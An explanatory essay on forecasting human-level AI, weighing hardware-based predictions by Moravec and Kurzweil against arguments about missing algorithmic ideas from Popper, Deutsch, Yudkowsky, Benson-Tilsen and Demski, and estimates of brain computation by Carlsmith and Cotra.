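# The unknown algorithm for human-level intelligence and how to forecast missing breakthroughs

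## The argument that faster computers are not enough

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI similarly, as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found that forecasts from prediction markets and models of computing trends centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers available to them, the median forecast was 2047 for the harder target of machines that outperform humans at every task.

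Forecasters have often started from hardware, because the speed and price of computers are easy to measure and have changed fairly smoothly for a century. An equally old objection is that a fast computer does nothing intelligent until somebody finds the right algorithm, and that nobody can predict the date of that discovery from computer prices.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. In present-day AI, programmers write a learning algorithm, and a computer runs it on many examples, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers (parameters) until the system performs well. This process is called training, and large language models such as GPT-4 are trained on text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Speed is the number of operations per second, so a slow machine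 can use as much compute as a fast one if it runs for longer.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in method, so that the same compute achieves more or less compute achieves the same. Forecasters combine it with hardware in a single number, effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute and A is the efficiency that better algorithms have added since some base year. Suppose a developer trains a system with 10^23 FLOP in the base year, when A is 1 by definition. Some years later the developer has 10^24 FLOP, and its methods now need only a quarter of the arithmetic to reach the same result, so A is 4. Effective compute is then 4 × 10^24 FLOP, forty times the original, although physical compute has grown only tenfold. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reasons the same way in remarks on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, where he gives the overall gain as "hardware times software".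 The formula treats a better algorithm as a bigger computer, so it fits badly when an idea makes possible something the old method could not do with any amount of compute, because no finite A can represent that gain.

### Dating AI by its hardware

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec traces his forecasts back to the early 1970s, when the mainframe he worked on was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly putting the shortfall at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

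*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, whose job a program could already do. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes about 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

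Moravec's earlier figures were lower. In 1974 he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10^12. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a cheap machine to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1998 paper he expected home computers to reach 10^14 before 2030. Between 1988 and 1998 his target rose tenfold, but his date for a cheap machine hardly changed because the price of computing was falling faster than he had assumed.

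A forecast of when computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI is a forecast of AI itself only if software keeps up, and Moravec argued that it would. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, while the machines available to AI researchers stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) and the field made little progress. After 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles cross-country. His main example was chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec credited the rise of chess machines to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase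 in the number of move sequences they could explore.

This is decent evidence that slow computers hold AI back, but weaker evidence that faster ones are enough. In chess, searching more positions directly improves play. In reading and speech, programs that learned from examples replaced hand-built ones during the same years that computers got faster, so the progress may not have come from speed alone.

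Moravec himself allowed time for software development. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that the software would come from robotics, as engineers added abilities a few at a time, roughly in the order evolution did. He expected reptile-like machines around 2000–2010 and robots that reason in 2030–2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicts that robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after his date for the hardware.

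Kurzweil allowed a much shorter lag. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that a functional simulation of every brain region would need 10^16 calculations per second, and he used that figure as the brain's speed. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he projected that $1,000 would buy that speed around 2023. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell the machine's conversation from a person's, by 2029. He forecast a "Singularity" in 2045, when the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times that of all human brains.

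Kurzweil also recognized the need for software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, quotes him calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". In an earlier talk, *The Singularity*, he had said that without the software, brain-level hardware is just "an extremely fast calculator". He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. But AI Impacts observes that he never converts this growth in brain data into years of work remaining. The software might develop fast and still come decades after the hardware.

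### What arrived by those dates

The supercomputer Moravec predicted in 1988 arrived early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. But AI researchers could not use such machines, and Moravec estimated that the onboard computer of the best self-navigating vehicles he was then building had about the brainpower of a guppy.

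By 2015 the hardware was cheap enough for a better test. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites an estimate, based on Moravec's method, that brain-equivalent computing power cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Running it for twenty years, about as long as a person takes to grow up, would have cost a little over $500,000 at that price. Yet nobody could produce a human-level mind at any price. As an example of the state of the art, Muehlhauser gave a general game-playing system that could not yet beat every Atari 2600 game. Either the algorithm was missing or Moravec's figure for the brain is far too low. It is unclear which, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude.

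Kurzweil's date for the hardware has also passed, but in his case the hardware fell short. The growth curve in his 2005 appendix implies that computing per dollar would increase by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023. His *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports a factor of about 11,200. An undated transcript on the note-sharing site Coconote, apparently of a Kurzweil talk, gives 65 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 6.5 × 10^13 for $1,000. That is about 150 times below his target, though close to Moravec's 10^14. The transcript is a weak source, but the figure in Kurzweil's own book also shows a shortfall.

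By 2023, AI had nonetheless advanced well beyond Atari, and language models could write essays and pass bar exams. Sarma and colleagues cite a scale by Dan Hendrycks and others that grades AI systems against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 27 percent on it, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 57 percent. Capability rose steeply as cheap hardware approached Moravec's figure, roughly as he would have expected. But the advance came from training large neural networks on text, whereas Kurzweil had counted on a reverse-engineered brain and Moravec on robots that first learned to see and move.

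### The objection, premise by premise

Stated in full, the objection to dating AI by its hardware is this:

1. A computer only carries out an algorithm.
2. Nobody knows an algorithm that would produce human-level intelligence on a computer people can build.
3. Faster computers do not supply that algorithm on any predictable schedule.
4. Therefore the date at which hardware matches the brain is not the date at which human-level AI arrives.

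The argument fails without premise 3, which is easy to leave out. If faster machines reliably led to the algorithm, not knowing it today would not matter to a forecast. The conclusion also does not imply that AI will arrive late. Great algorithms can make up for weak hardware, as Muehlhauser points out, and crude algorithms can work if they are given enough computation. Human-level AI could therefore come before brain-level hardware or long after it.

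Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Muehlhauser found that most AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the bottleneck. He gives the example of the honeybee. Computers have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet engineers cannot build tiny robots that find their own energy and build homes together in the wild. Faster hardware can still improve AI, however. Although extra speed only makes a calculator give the same answer sooner, it can let a learning algorithm give a better one. Brundage (2015) notes in *Modeling Progress in AI* that faster chips let researchers train networks with more parameters on more data, and so solve harder problems with the same method.

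People who expect current methods to suffice reject premise 2. They think the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is already the algorithm in outline, and that only routine refinement and scaling remain. Scaling means adding compute, data and parameters while keeping the method much the same. Sarma and colleagues put the dispute over scaling and architecture first among the cruxes that divide AGI forecasters.

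On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, considered four possible obstacles to superintelligence: too little data, too little hardware, software too complicated for people to write, and a missing theoretical insight. lsusr chose the missing insight and thought that more hardware would not bring existing algorithms to human level. A commenter, Donald Hobson, replied that a hundred times GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would possibly be enough, and that simulated evolution very likely would be, given enough compute. Premise 2 needs the words "on a computer people can build" because of his second suggestion. Even if an algorithm is known and sufficient, it is useless for a forecast if it needs a computer nobody will ever own.

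Moravec would have disputed premise 3, and Brundage explains how faster hardware could help researchers find algorithms. They find them partly by trial, and faster hardware lets them run more experiments, of more kinds, in a given time. Deep learning is a plausible example. Many people attribute its progress to combining certain learning algorithms with graphics chips designed for other purposes, and Muehlhauser doubts that the contributions of the two can be cleanly separated. Faster hardware therefore shortens the search, but to predict when it will end, a forecaster would also have to know how much searching is left.

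People who think essential ideas are missing accept all three premises. McCarthy in effect accepted them when the computers in question ran at 1 MIPS.

### What kind of unknown the algorithm is

A known unknown is a gap that forecasters can name, although they do not know how or when someone will fill it. An unknown unknown is a gap that nobody has named, so no list or model includes it. The algorithm for human-level intelligence as a whole is a known unknown, even though nobody has written it down. Brains are physical systems that produce human-level intelligence, so some sufficient procedure exists, assuming that a computer can carry out whatever the brain does that matters here. Researchers have been looking for a procedure that produces human-level intelligence for as long as the field has existed. Only parts of the algorithm can be unknown unknowns, if they are ingredients that no one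 has thought to list.

The brain's example doesn't show how long the procedure is or whether people can find it. lsusr suspects that the core of human learning would fit in a handful of scientific papers about as long and complex as Einstein's from 1905, but admits this is gut instinct.

A forecaster could be in any of three situations. In the first, current methods will reach human-level intelligence with more compute and steady refinement. Trends in effective compute are then direct evidence about when that will happen, and the main uncertainty is how much effective compute is needed.

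Perhaps pieces are missing and researchers can name them. Muehlhauser describes forecasters who reason that human-level AI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to join logical reasoning to statistical learning, among other things. Since none of these is close, they conclude that human-level AI must be at least twenty years away. A list like this is better than nothing, because people can argue about each item. But Muehlhauser had seen hardly anyone support the number of years with more than gut feeling. Researchers can also name a gap long before they know how to fill it. Long-term memory was on his sample list in 2016, and it was still a critical deficit on the scale by Hendrycks and others in 2025. Identifying that gap doesn't establish whether closing it takes a new insight or only engineering.

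There may also be missing pieces that nobody has named. Muehlhauser's example calls them X and Y, since a placeholder is about all that anyone can write for such a piece. McCarthy similarly counted the Newtons and Einsteins needed without saying what they would discover. A forecaster might list few gaps because AI is nearly finished or because the field has not yet run into its next obstacle, and the two cases can look exactly alike. Muehlhauser, who gave hardware extrapolation very little weight, ended up with a 70 percent interval of roughly 10 to 120 years from 2016, and called even that unstable.

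## Whether an undiscovered idea can be forecast

Anyone who thinks a piece of the algorithm is missing, and still wants a date, has to forecast an idea that nobody has had yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic rules this out. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked historicism, by which he meant the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its next stages. An online essay on the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, outlines his proof:

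1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Premise 2 is the key step, as an article on Mises Wire points out. Popper argued for it by saying that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today.

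The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who lectured on *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* (1972), used the example of the wheel to argue that predicting an invention requires inventing it. Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the listeners ask what a wheel is. Once the predictor has explained it properly, the idea of the wheel already exists, so there is no future invention left to predict. In a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb draws the milder conclusion that knowing about a future technology would let people start developing it right away.

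The physicist David Deutsch applied Popper's philosophy to AI in *Creative Blocks* (2012). He counts a program as an AGI only if it has every cognitive ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. In an abridged version on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he argues that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to emulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought the field had made no progress in six decades because researchers misunderstood how people create knowledge. Popper and Deutsch hold that people guess at explanations and then criticise them, while AI researchers were trying to build machines that derive ideas from experience and reward. In the *Aeon Magazine* version, Deutsch compares building an AGI without first understanding in detail how it works to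 building ever taller skyscrapers and expecting them to learn to fly.

Deutsch's most specific argument is that a programmer can't specify a new idea in advance. Someone who writes a temperature converter can say beforehand which outputs are correct. But if a program is supposed to produce a new explanation of dark matter, a programmer who lists the acceptable explanations has already thought of them, so none of them is new. In a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader objected that a program could generate hypotheses and check them against existing data without anybody having listed the right one. Another replied that trying every hypothesis is hopeless, like a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. Go programs later beat the best players by using neural networks trained to pick out the few moves worth searching. Deutsch is right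 that nobody can write the new answer into the specification, but a test for a good answer can be much easier to write than the answer.

Deutsch's essay gives no reason to expect AGI late. He reasons that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the relevant information must be in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and perhaps a single idea is missing. A LessWrong reader pointed out a gap in this argument. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the difference in DNA covers only the fourth. As for the lack of progress, Deutsch holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to a summary of an undated talk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. That may be true on his definition. If AGI means doing nearly all the intellectual work people do, language models were progress,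 and their makers built them without the theory of knowledge he thought they needed.

### Dating a discovery without describing it

The Stone Age prophet who explains how the wheel works has already invented it. A vaguer prediction, that people will one day move heavy loads without dragging them, doesn't require knowing how. Even the idea of rolling would not have been enough to build a cart. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates the invention to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting alloys and building canals and sailboats. A cylinder rolling on its edge is easy to imagine, but attaching a platform that stays still was hard and required an axle. Somebody could therefore have foreseen rolling vehicles long before anyone could build one. The prediction that human-level AI will arrive is similarly vague, so people can make it without knowing the algorithm.

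Forecasters can sometimes predict the date of an advance that depends on undiscovered ideas. Moravec's 1988 forecast of supercomputer speeds came true, although engineers first had to invent chips and manufacturing methods that he could not have described. A forecast made by extending a trend can be useful without being infallible, though Popper could object that the method is not scientific, because trends stop.

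Moravec's forecast was easier to get right because it depended on a great many inventions, most of them small. Suppose a technology needs ideas that must be found one after another, and each has a constant chance of being found in any given year. If it needs 100 ideas that take six months each on average, the expected wait is 50 years, with a standard deviation of only 5 years. If it needs one idea that takes 50 years on average, the expected wait is the same but the standard deviation is 50 years. A forecaster who knew these averages exactly could therefore predict fairly well when the 100 small ideas would all be found, but could hardly predict when the single large one would be.

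In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that we can predict that AGI will eventually arrive, but not when. He expects it to arrive because people keep working on it and making progress, and because brains show that the problem has a solution. But people also foresaw nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight without knowing that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Two years beforehand, some people still said it would take fifty years, while others had announced success decades too early.

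Some evidence suggests that the timing of inventions depends on more than one person's inspiration. Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, reports that at least three people besides Alexander Graham Bell and his rival Elisha Gray had built working telephones years before Bell won the master patent. If several people reach an invention independently, existing technology has probably made it feasible. But to use this, a forecaster would have to know which conditions an invention still needs, and people disagree about what those are for AGI.

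### The unknown key and the unknown lock

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters. His Moravec treats the date of brain-level hardware as the date of AI itself, which simplifies the real one. Yudkowsky replies that the timing of AGI depends on three things, and only one of them appears on Moravec's graph. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t in which

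H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H(t) is the computing power available in year t, K(t) is what people know by then about cognition and algorithms, and R is the computing power an AGI would need given that knowledge. Yudkowsky expects H to reach R eventually, because H rises over time and R falls as knowledge grows. But nobody has a graph of K, or of how R depends on it.

The forecast depends heavily on how far today's machines fall short of the computing power required. Suppose available computing power grows tenfold every five years, and better knowledge cuts the requirement tenfold over the same period. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 100 every five years, so a 100-fold shortfall would close in five years and a 10^12-fold shortfall in thirty.

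Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computation as R. Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how the brain turns computation into intelligence, nor how the first AGI will do it, and that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". If R is independent of the brain's figure, learning that figure does not change the forecast of R. He gives the example that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People recognize that this inference is absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy, and he thinks they would recognize the same problem with computation if they knew as much about it.

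Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec argues in his own defense that evolution produced general intelligence with about 10^13 operations per second and no foresight, so engineers with that much computing power should be able to work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky answers that by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders.

Full independence is too strong a claim, though. The brain is a working example, so its figure is a ceiling on R for a civilisation that knows everything useful about intelligence. Yudkowsky himself is confident that the true minimum is lower, partly because chips can perform a long series of steps far faster than neurons can. But the date depends on R at today's level of knowledge, where the ceiling doesn't apply.

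He also refuses to put a wide range around Moravec's date. In the dialogue a character called Humbali argues that a humble forecaster, having nothing better, should be very uncertain but centre that uncertainty on 2010. Yudkowsky replies that a number obtained by a bad method doesn't become a good midpoint when someone adds error bars. (He makes the same complaint about Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecasting model that starts from the brain's computation.)

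### Minds that need many ideas

Yudkowsky leaves open how much knowledge is missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about risks from AI, suspects it is a lot. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he defends the "conceptual AGI" view, that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. By AGI he means a system that works out how to work things out, and so can change the world as humanity has. His examples of the ideas include search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. He claims, "though not super strongly", that people don't yet have enough such ideas, and his median date for AGI was around 2075.

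Benson-Tilsen uses this view to answer an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman points out that developers are increasing the compute used for AI about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history. He argues that they are therefore passing the amounts of compute AGI might require unusually quickly, which makes the chance of AGI in any one year unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning if developers are scaling up every input that AGI needs, but he thinks original thought about intelligence is also necessary and has grown much less. Many new researchers work on variations of the same existing ideas, and extra people can't do much to speed up a chain of insights in which each depends on the last.

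Benson-Tilsen often hears that AGI could come at any time because the old obstacles are gone. He calls this the "no blockers" intuition, and replies that a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing is stopping it; somebody has to design it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AGI much sooner, offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders get results without understanding the genes they select. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders start with animals that evolution has already optimised, while AI developers have no such stock of working minds to select from. He also isn't persuaded that, with so many people trying, somebody will find whatever is missing. That may happen, but a prediction that people will have the ideas isn't evidence that they already have them.

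A related intuition is that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Benson-Tilsen grants that evolution used something like self-play, but says it was a much richer form containing ideas that AlphaZero lacks. A research paper can therefore seem to supply X when it supplies only a weak version. This is a good reason not to infer from a short list of missing pieces that human-level intelligence is close. It doesn't show that the richer version requires a new idea, since ordinary engineering sometimes turns a weak version into a strong one.

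### Retries and changes of method

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued the other side in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Benson-Tilsen. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gave about even odds that a general intelligence capable of rapid, unbounded self-improvement would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4 percent chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030.

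Benson-Tilsen argued, roughly, that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which silicon doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Benson-Tilsen also argued that there is no strong evidence that people have most of these ideas, so a forecaster should be fairly uncertain about the date and spread the probability over a long period. Demski agreed that ideas are necessary but expected them to be easier to find. He added that a pile of steel is much more likely to become a bridge when people are trying to build one. He also thought that being able to talk to a computer as one talks to a person would be strong evidence of progress, unless one accepts Benson-Tilsen's "missing update", the claim that conversation turned out to need less intelligence than people had supposed.

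Demski's main evidence was that AI companies had changed their methods when the old ones ran into limits. The early GPT models learned to predict human text, which limited them to roughly what people can write in large quantities. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained on human ratings of answers. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so the limit rose. Reasoning models followed in September 2024. Their developers gave them problems whose answers a computer can check, and trained them on the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. For such problems the limit is what a computer can check, which may be far above human performance.

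These changes are evidence against extrapolating the limits of one training method to the whole field. They are weaker evidence that the companies can produce the kind of idea Benson-Tilsen has in mind, because both relied on reinforcement learning (training by reward), which was decades old. Benson-Tilsen said that most people never have one of these deep ideas, and that giving researchers ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. Demski asked which history Benson-Tilsen was generalising from. In Demski's experience, a programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by improving several parts of it, and AI researchers have the advantage of being able to test quickly whether a change works.

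They also disagreed about how to interpret experiments. Language models need far more text than a child does, and Demski once attributed this to a basic flaw in the transformer. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. With some changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the data, transformers reached the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was still much worse than a human. Demski answered that under his old theory, even GPT-2's level should have been impossible with so little data, and that these were low-budget efforts. The result refutes a strict version of that theory, but it leaves open whether the same approach would reach human level.

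At a live debate between the two, an attendee named Mateusz raised the problem of gaps that nobody has described. He borrowed an argument from AI safety, in which a pessimist names a danger, an optimist proposes a fix, and they repeat this until the pessimist says the optimist should expect a further danger that neither has thought of. Mateusz suggested that Demski was in the optimist's position about capabilities. Demski could suggest a remedy for each shortcoming of language models that Benson-Tilsen named, but after enough rounds he should expect shortcomings that nobody had yet described. Demski called this the whack-a-mole argument.

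He replied that safety differs from capabilities because the first uncaught flaw in a superintelligent system could be fatal, whereas researchers whose new model disappoints can try again as often as they like. He also thought that AI might take over much of the research before people had fixed every flaw. Unlimited retries are a good reason to expect success eventually, but not by a particular date. Suppose each gap takes eighteen months to close and becomes visible only after researchers have closed the one before. Three hidden gaps would then take four and a half years to close, and twenty would take thirty years. Demski's forecast holds only if there are few gaps or the later ones close much faster.

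### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a task. Benson-Tilsen, paraphrasing Sutton, gives deep learning and massive tree search as examples of the winning methods.

Benson-Tilsen reads Sutton's lesson as moving the problem from working out how to do a task to working out how to aim computing power at it. He disagrees with people who conclude that computing power matters in AI but clever algorithms do not, because somebody still has to come up with general methods such as deep learning and tree search.

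He is right about the logic, but the lesson still weakens his side of the argument. If Sutton is right, a general method could learn many of the items on a list of missing parts, such as a planner or a module for logical reasoning, so nobody would have to invent them one by one. Demski drew a similar conclusion from recent history. He said he was surprised by how much of AI's progress came from scaling up, and had become more sceptical that it needs once-a-century insights. The bitter lesson is therefore a reason to expect fewer missing ideas, but it can't show that there are none, because its evidence comes from tasks for which researchers did eventually find a suitable general method.

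### Algorithms that nobody wrote

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the procedures a language model uses to answer questions, and people only partly understand them. This weakens the premise that someone must invent the algorithm for human-level intelligence, since inventing a process that finds it would be enough. Evolution was such a process, and it produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, which also counts against Deutsch's skyscraper comparison.

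The search might succeed while its designers are aiming at something narrower. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes a model that learns to recognise handwriting but is far more powerful than the task needs. With enough handwritten treatises to learn from, it would have to predict what the writers were likely to say next, and someone could then hold a philosophical conversation with it. If learning a narrow task can require general intelligence in this way, there may be no distinct moment of discovery to forecast.

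Benson-Tilsen doubts that present training can find the core algorithms. A large enough network may contain some setting of its parameters that amounts to a mind, but training doesn't search all the settings, and it can only reward what shows up in its data and tasks. Mathematicians publish proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts and discarded ideas behind them, so a model trained on the proofs gets little evidence of how they were discovered. He adds that in evolution, a genetic change that improves thinking over twenty years of life can spread, whereas AI training mostly rewards short tasks with clear scores.

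Demski accepted that a crux for both of them was whether systems that developers could plausibly build soon can represent the important procedures, and whether the training data would select for them. He thought they could. He argued that a model that keeps getting better at proving theorems must eventually invent new abstractions while it reasons, even if nobody ever wrote such abstractions down. He also cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which a language model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model was only attaching concepts it already had to a new label. The experiment shows that a model can infer something not stated in its training data, but not that it can invent a new concept.

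Someone who expects training to find the algorithm can't treat the lack of a known design as evidence that AGI is far away, because nobody would need to know the design beforehand. But they still need a reason to think that this particular search, with this data, will find it. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about simulating evolution on a computer. He broadly agrees that it would work with enough compute, but he expects that early attempts would produce almost nothing and that finding shortcuts would itself require conceptual progress.

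### Which way ignorance moves the date

In a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander described the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that advanced AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Not knowing the outcome is no evidence that it will be good. Alexander was writing about danger, but people make the same mistake about dates when they say that AGI must be a long way off because nobody knows how to build it. People with the "no blockers" intuition make the reverse mistake when they treat the lack of a known obstacle as evidence that AGI is close.

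Ignorance by itself widens a forecast in both directions. In Yudkowsky's inequality, a forecaster who becomes less sure of R has to allow for AGI needing much less computing power than expected as well as much more. An undiscovered idea could be an extra requirement or a shortcut that makes several known requirements unnecessary.

If a forecaster gets a date by adding up the named gaps, allowing for unnamed ones moves it later. Suppose the list has two gaps, and researchers have an independent 60 percent chance of closing each by 2035. The chance that they close both is 36 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance of a third, unnamed gap with the same odds of closing, the total falls to 0.36 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 29 percent. An extra requirement can only lower the figure. A forecast that allows for unknown shortcuts but not unknown requirements will therefore be too early, and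 one that allows for unknown requirements but not unknown shortcuts will be too late.

How doubt should change a forecast also depends on where the forecast starts. If someone is nearly certain of AGI within five years, their forecast can be too late by at most five years but too early by centuries, so more doubt mostly moves probability later. For someone who is nearly certain that AGI won't come before 2100, the same doubt should move some probability earlier. Benson-Tilsen says that an uninformed forecast is a long one. This is true compared with Demski's forecast, but an uninformed forecast also leaves some chance of AGI within a few years.

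A forecast that concentrates its probability in a few years needs a specific reason, and Benson-Tilsen asked Demski for his. If AGI had a constant 10 percent chance of arriving each year, like drawing a winning ball from an urn, the chance within five years would be about 41 percent, and five years without AGI would leave the chance for the sixth at 10 percent. Demski answered that much of the current speed of progress comes from exponentially growing investment in computing clusters, which can't continue past 2030 unless something extraordinary happens. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he thinks progress will probably slow, and he would also count its absence as some evidence against deep learning, so his odds for each later year would fall sharply.

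## What brains and evolution show about the algorithm

Human brains are the only known systems with human-level intelligence, and evolution is the only process known to have produced one. Measurements of brains and genomes put rough limits on the algorithm's length and the computing power it needs. They are much less useful for estimating how hard the algorithm is to find, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

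### Computing power to match a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the computing power that would be enough to do what a brain does. He gave most weight to counting the operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.

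A rough count starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each one passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the range Carlsmith found plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

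Carlsmith checked the range against other methods. One scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith trusted this less, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and some newer models of retinal neurons need far more computation. Another method gives an upper limit, based on the brain's energy use and the least energy a computer can physically use to erase a bit. All these figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a better algorithm than the brain's could need less.

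Hardware had reached this range by the time Carlsmith wrote. A $10,000 Nvidia V100 chip performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 at the low precision that neural networks tolerate, so one chip matches Carlsmith's central figure and 100,000 reach 10^20. His calculation left out memory and the speed of moving data, which could still be obstacles. But unless the true requirement is far above his range, computers can already run the algorithm, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

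Developers now get much of their software by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. Brains learn too, so it is fairer to compare training a model with raising a person. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the report behind the Bio Anchors model, Cotra (2020) calculates that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. (TAI is transformative AI, which would speed up economic growth about tenfold.)

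GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate cited in *Foom & Doom 1* by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025). That is about twenty times as much computation as a person's brain does in its first 32 years, yet GPT-4 was well short of human level. Either brains use a better learning algorithm, or babies are born with a lot that evolution has already worked out. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. She also points out that AI systems need far more experience than people do, with GPT-3 training on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

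### A short program can be hard to find

Whatever babies inherit has to fit in the genome, apart from what the egg cell and the womb supply. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (Cotra uses 750.) Only part of this concerns the brain.

The human genome holds about 775 megabytes, far too little to describe an adult brain. Recording one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much. The genes must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain and letting it learn, and most of the detail must come from development and experience. This is good evidence that the innate part of human intelligence is small compared with what a large neural network stores.

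The size of the human genome is weaker evidence that a programmer could write the algorithm in 775 megabytes, because genes depend on the chemistry of living cells to carry out their instructions. The programmer would have to simulate that chemistry or find a substitute. We also can't learn much about intelligence in particular from the genome's total length, since a mouse genome is about the same size as a human one.

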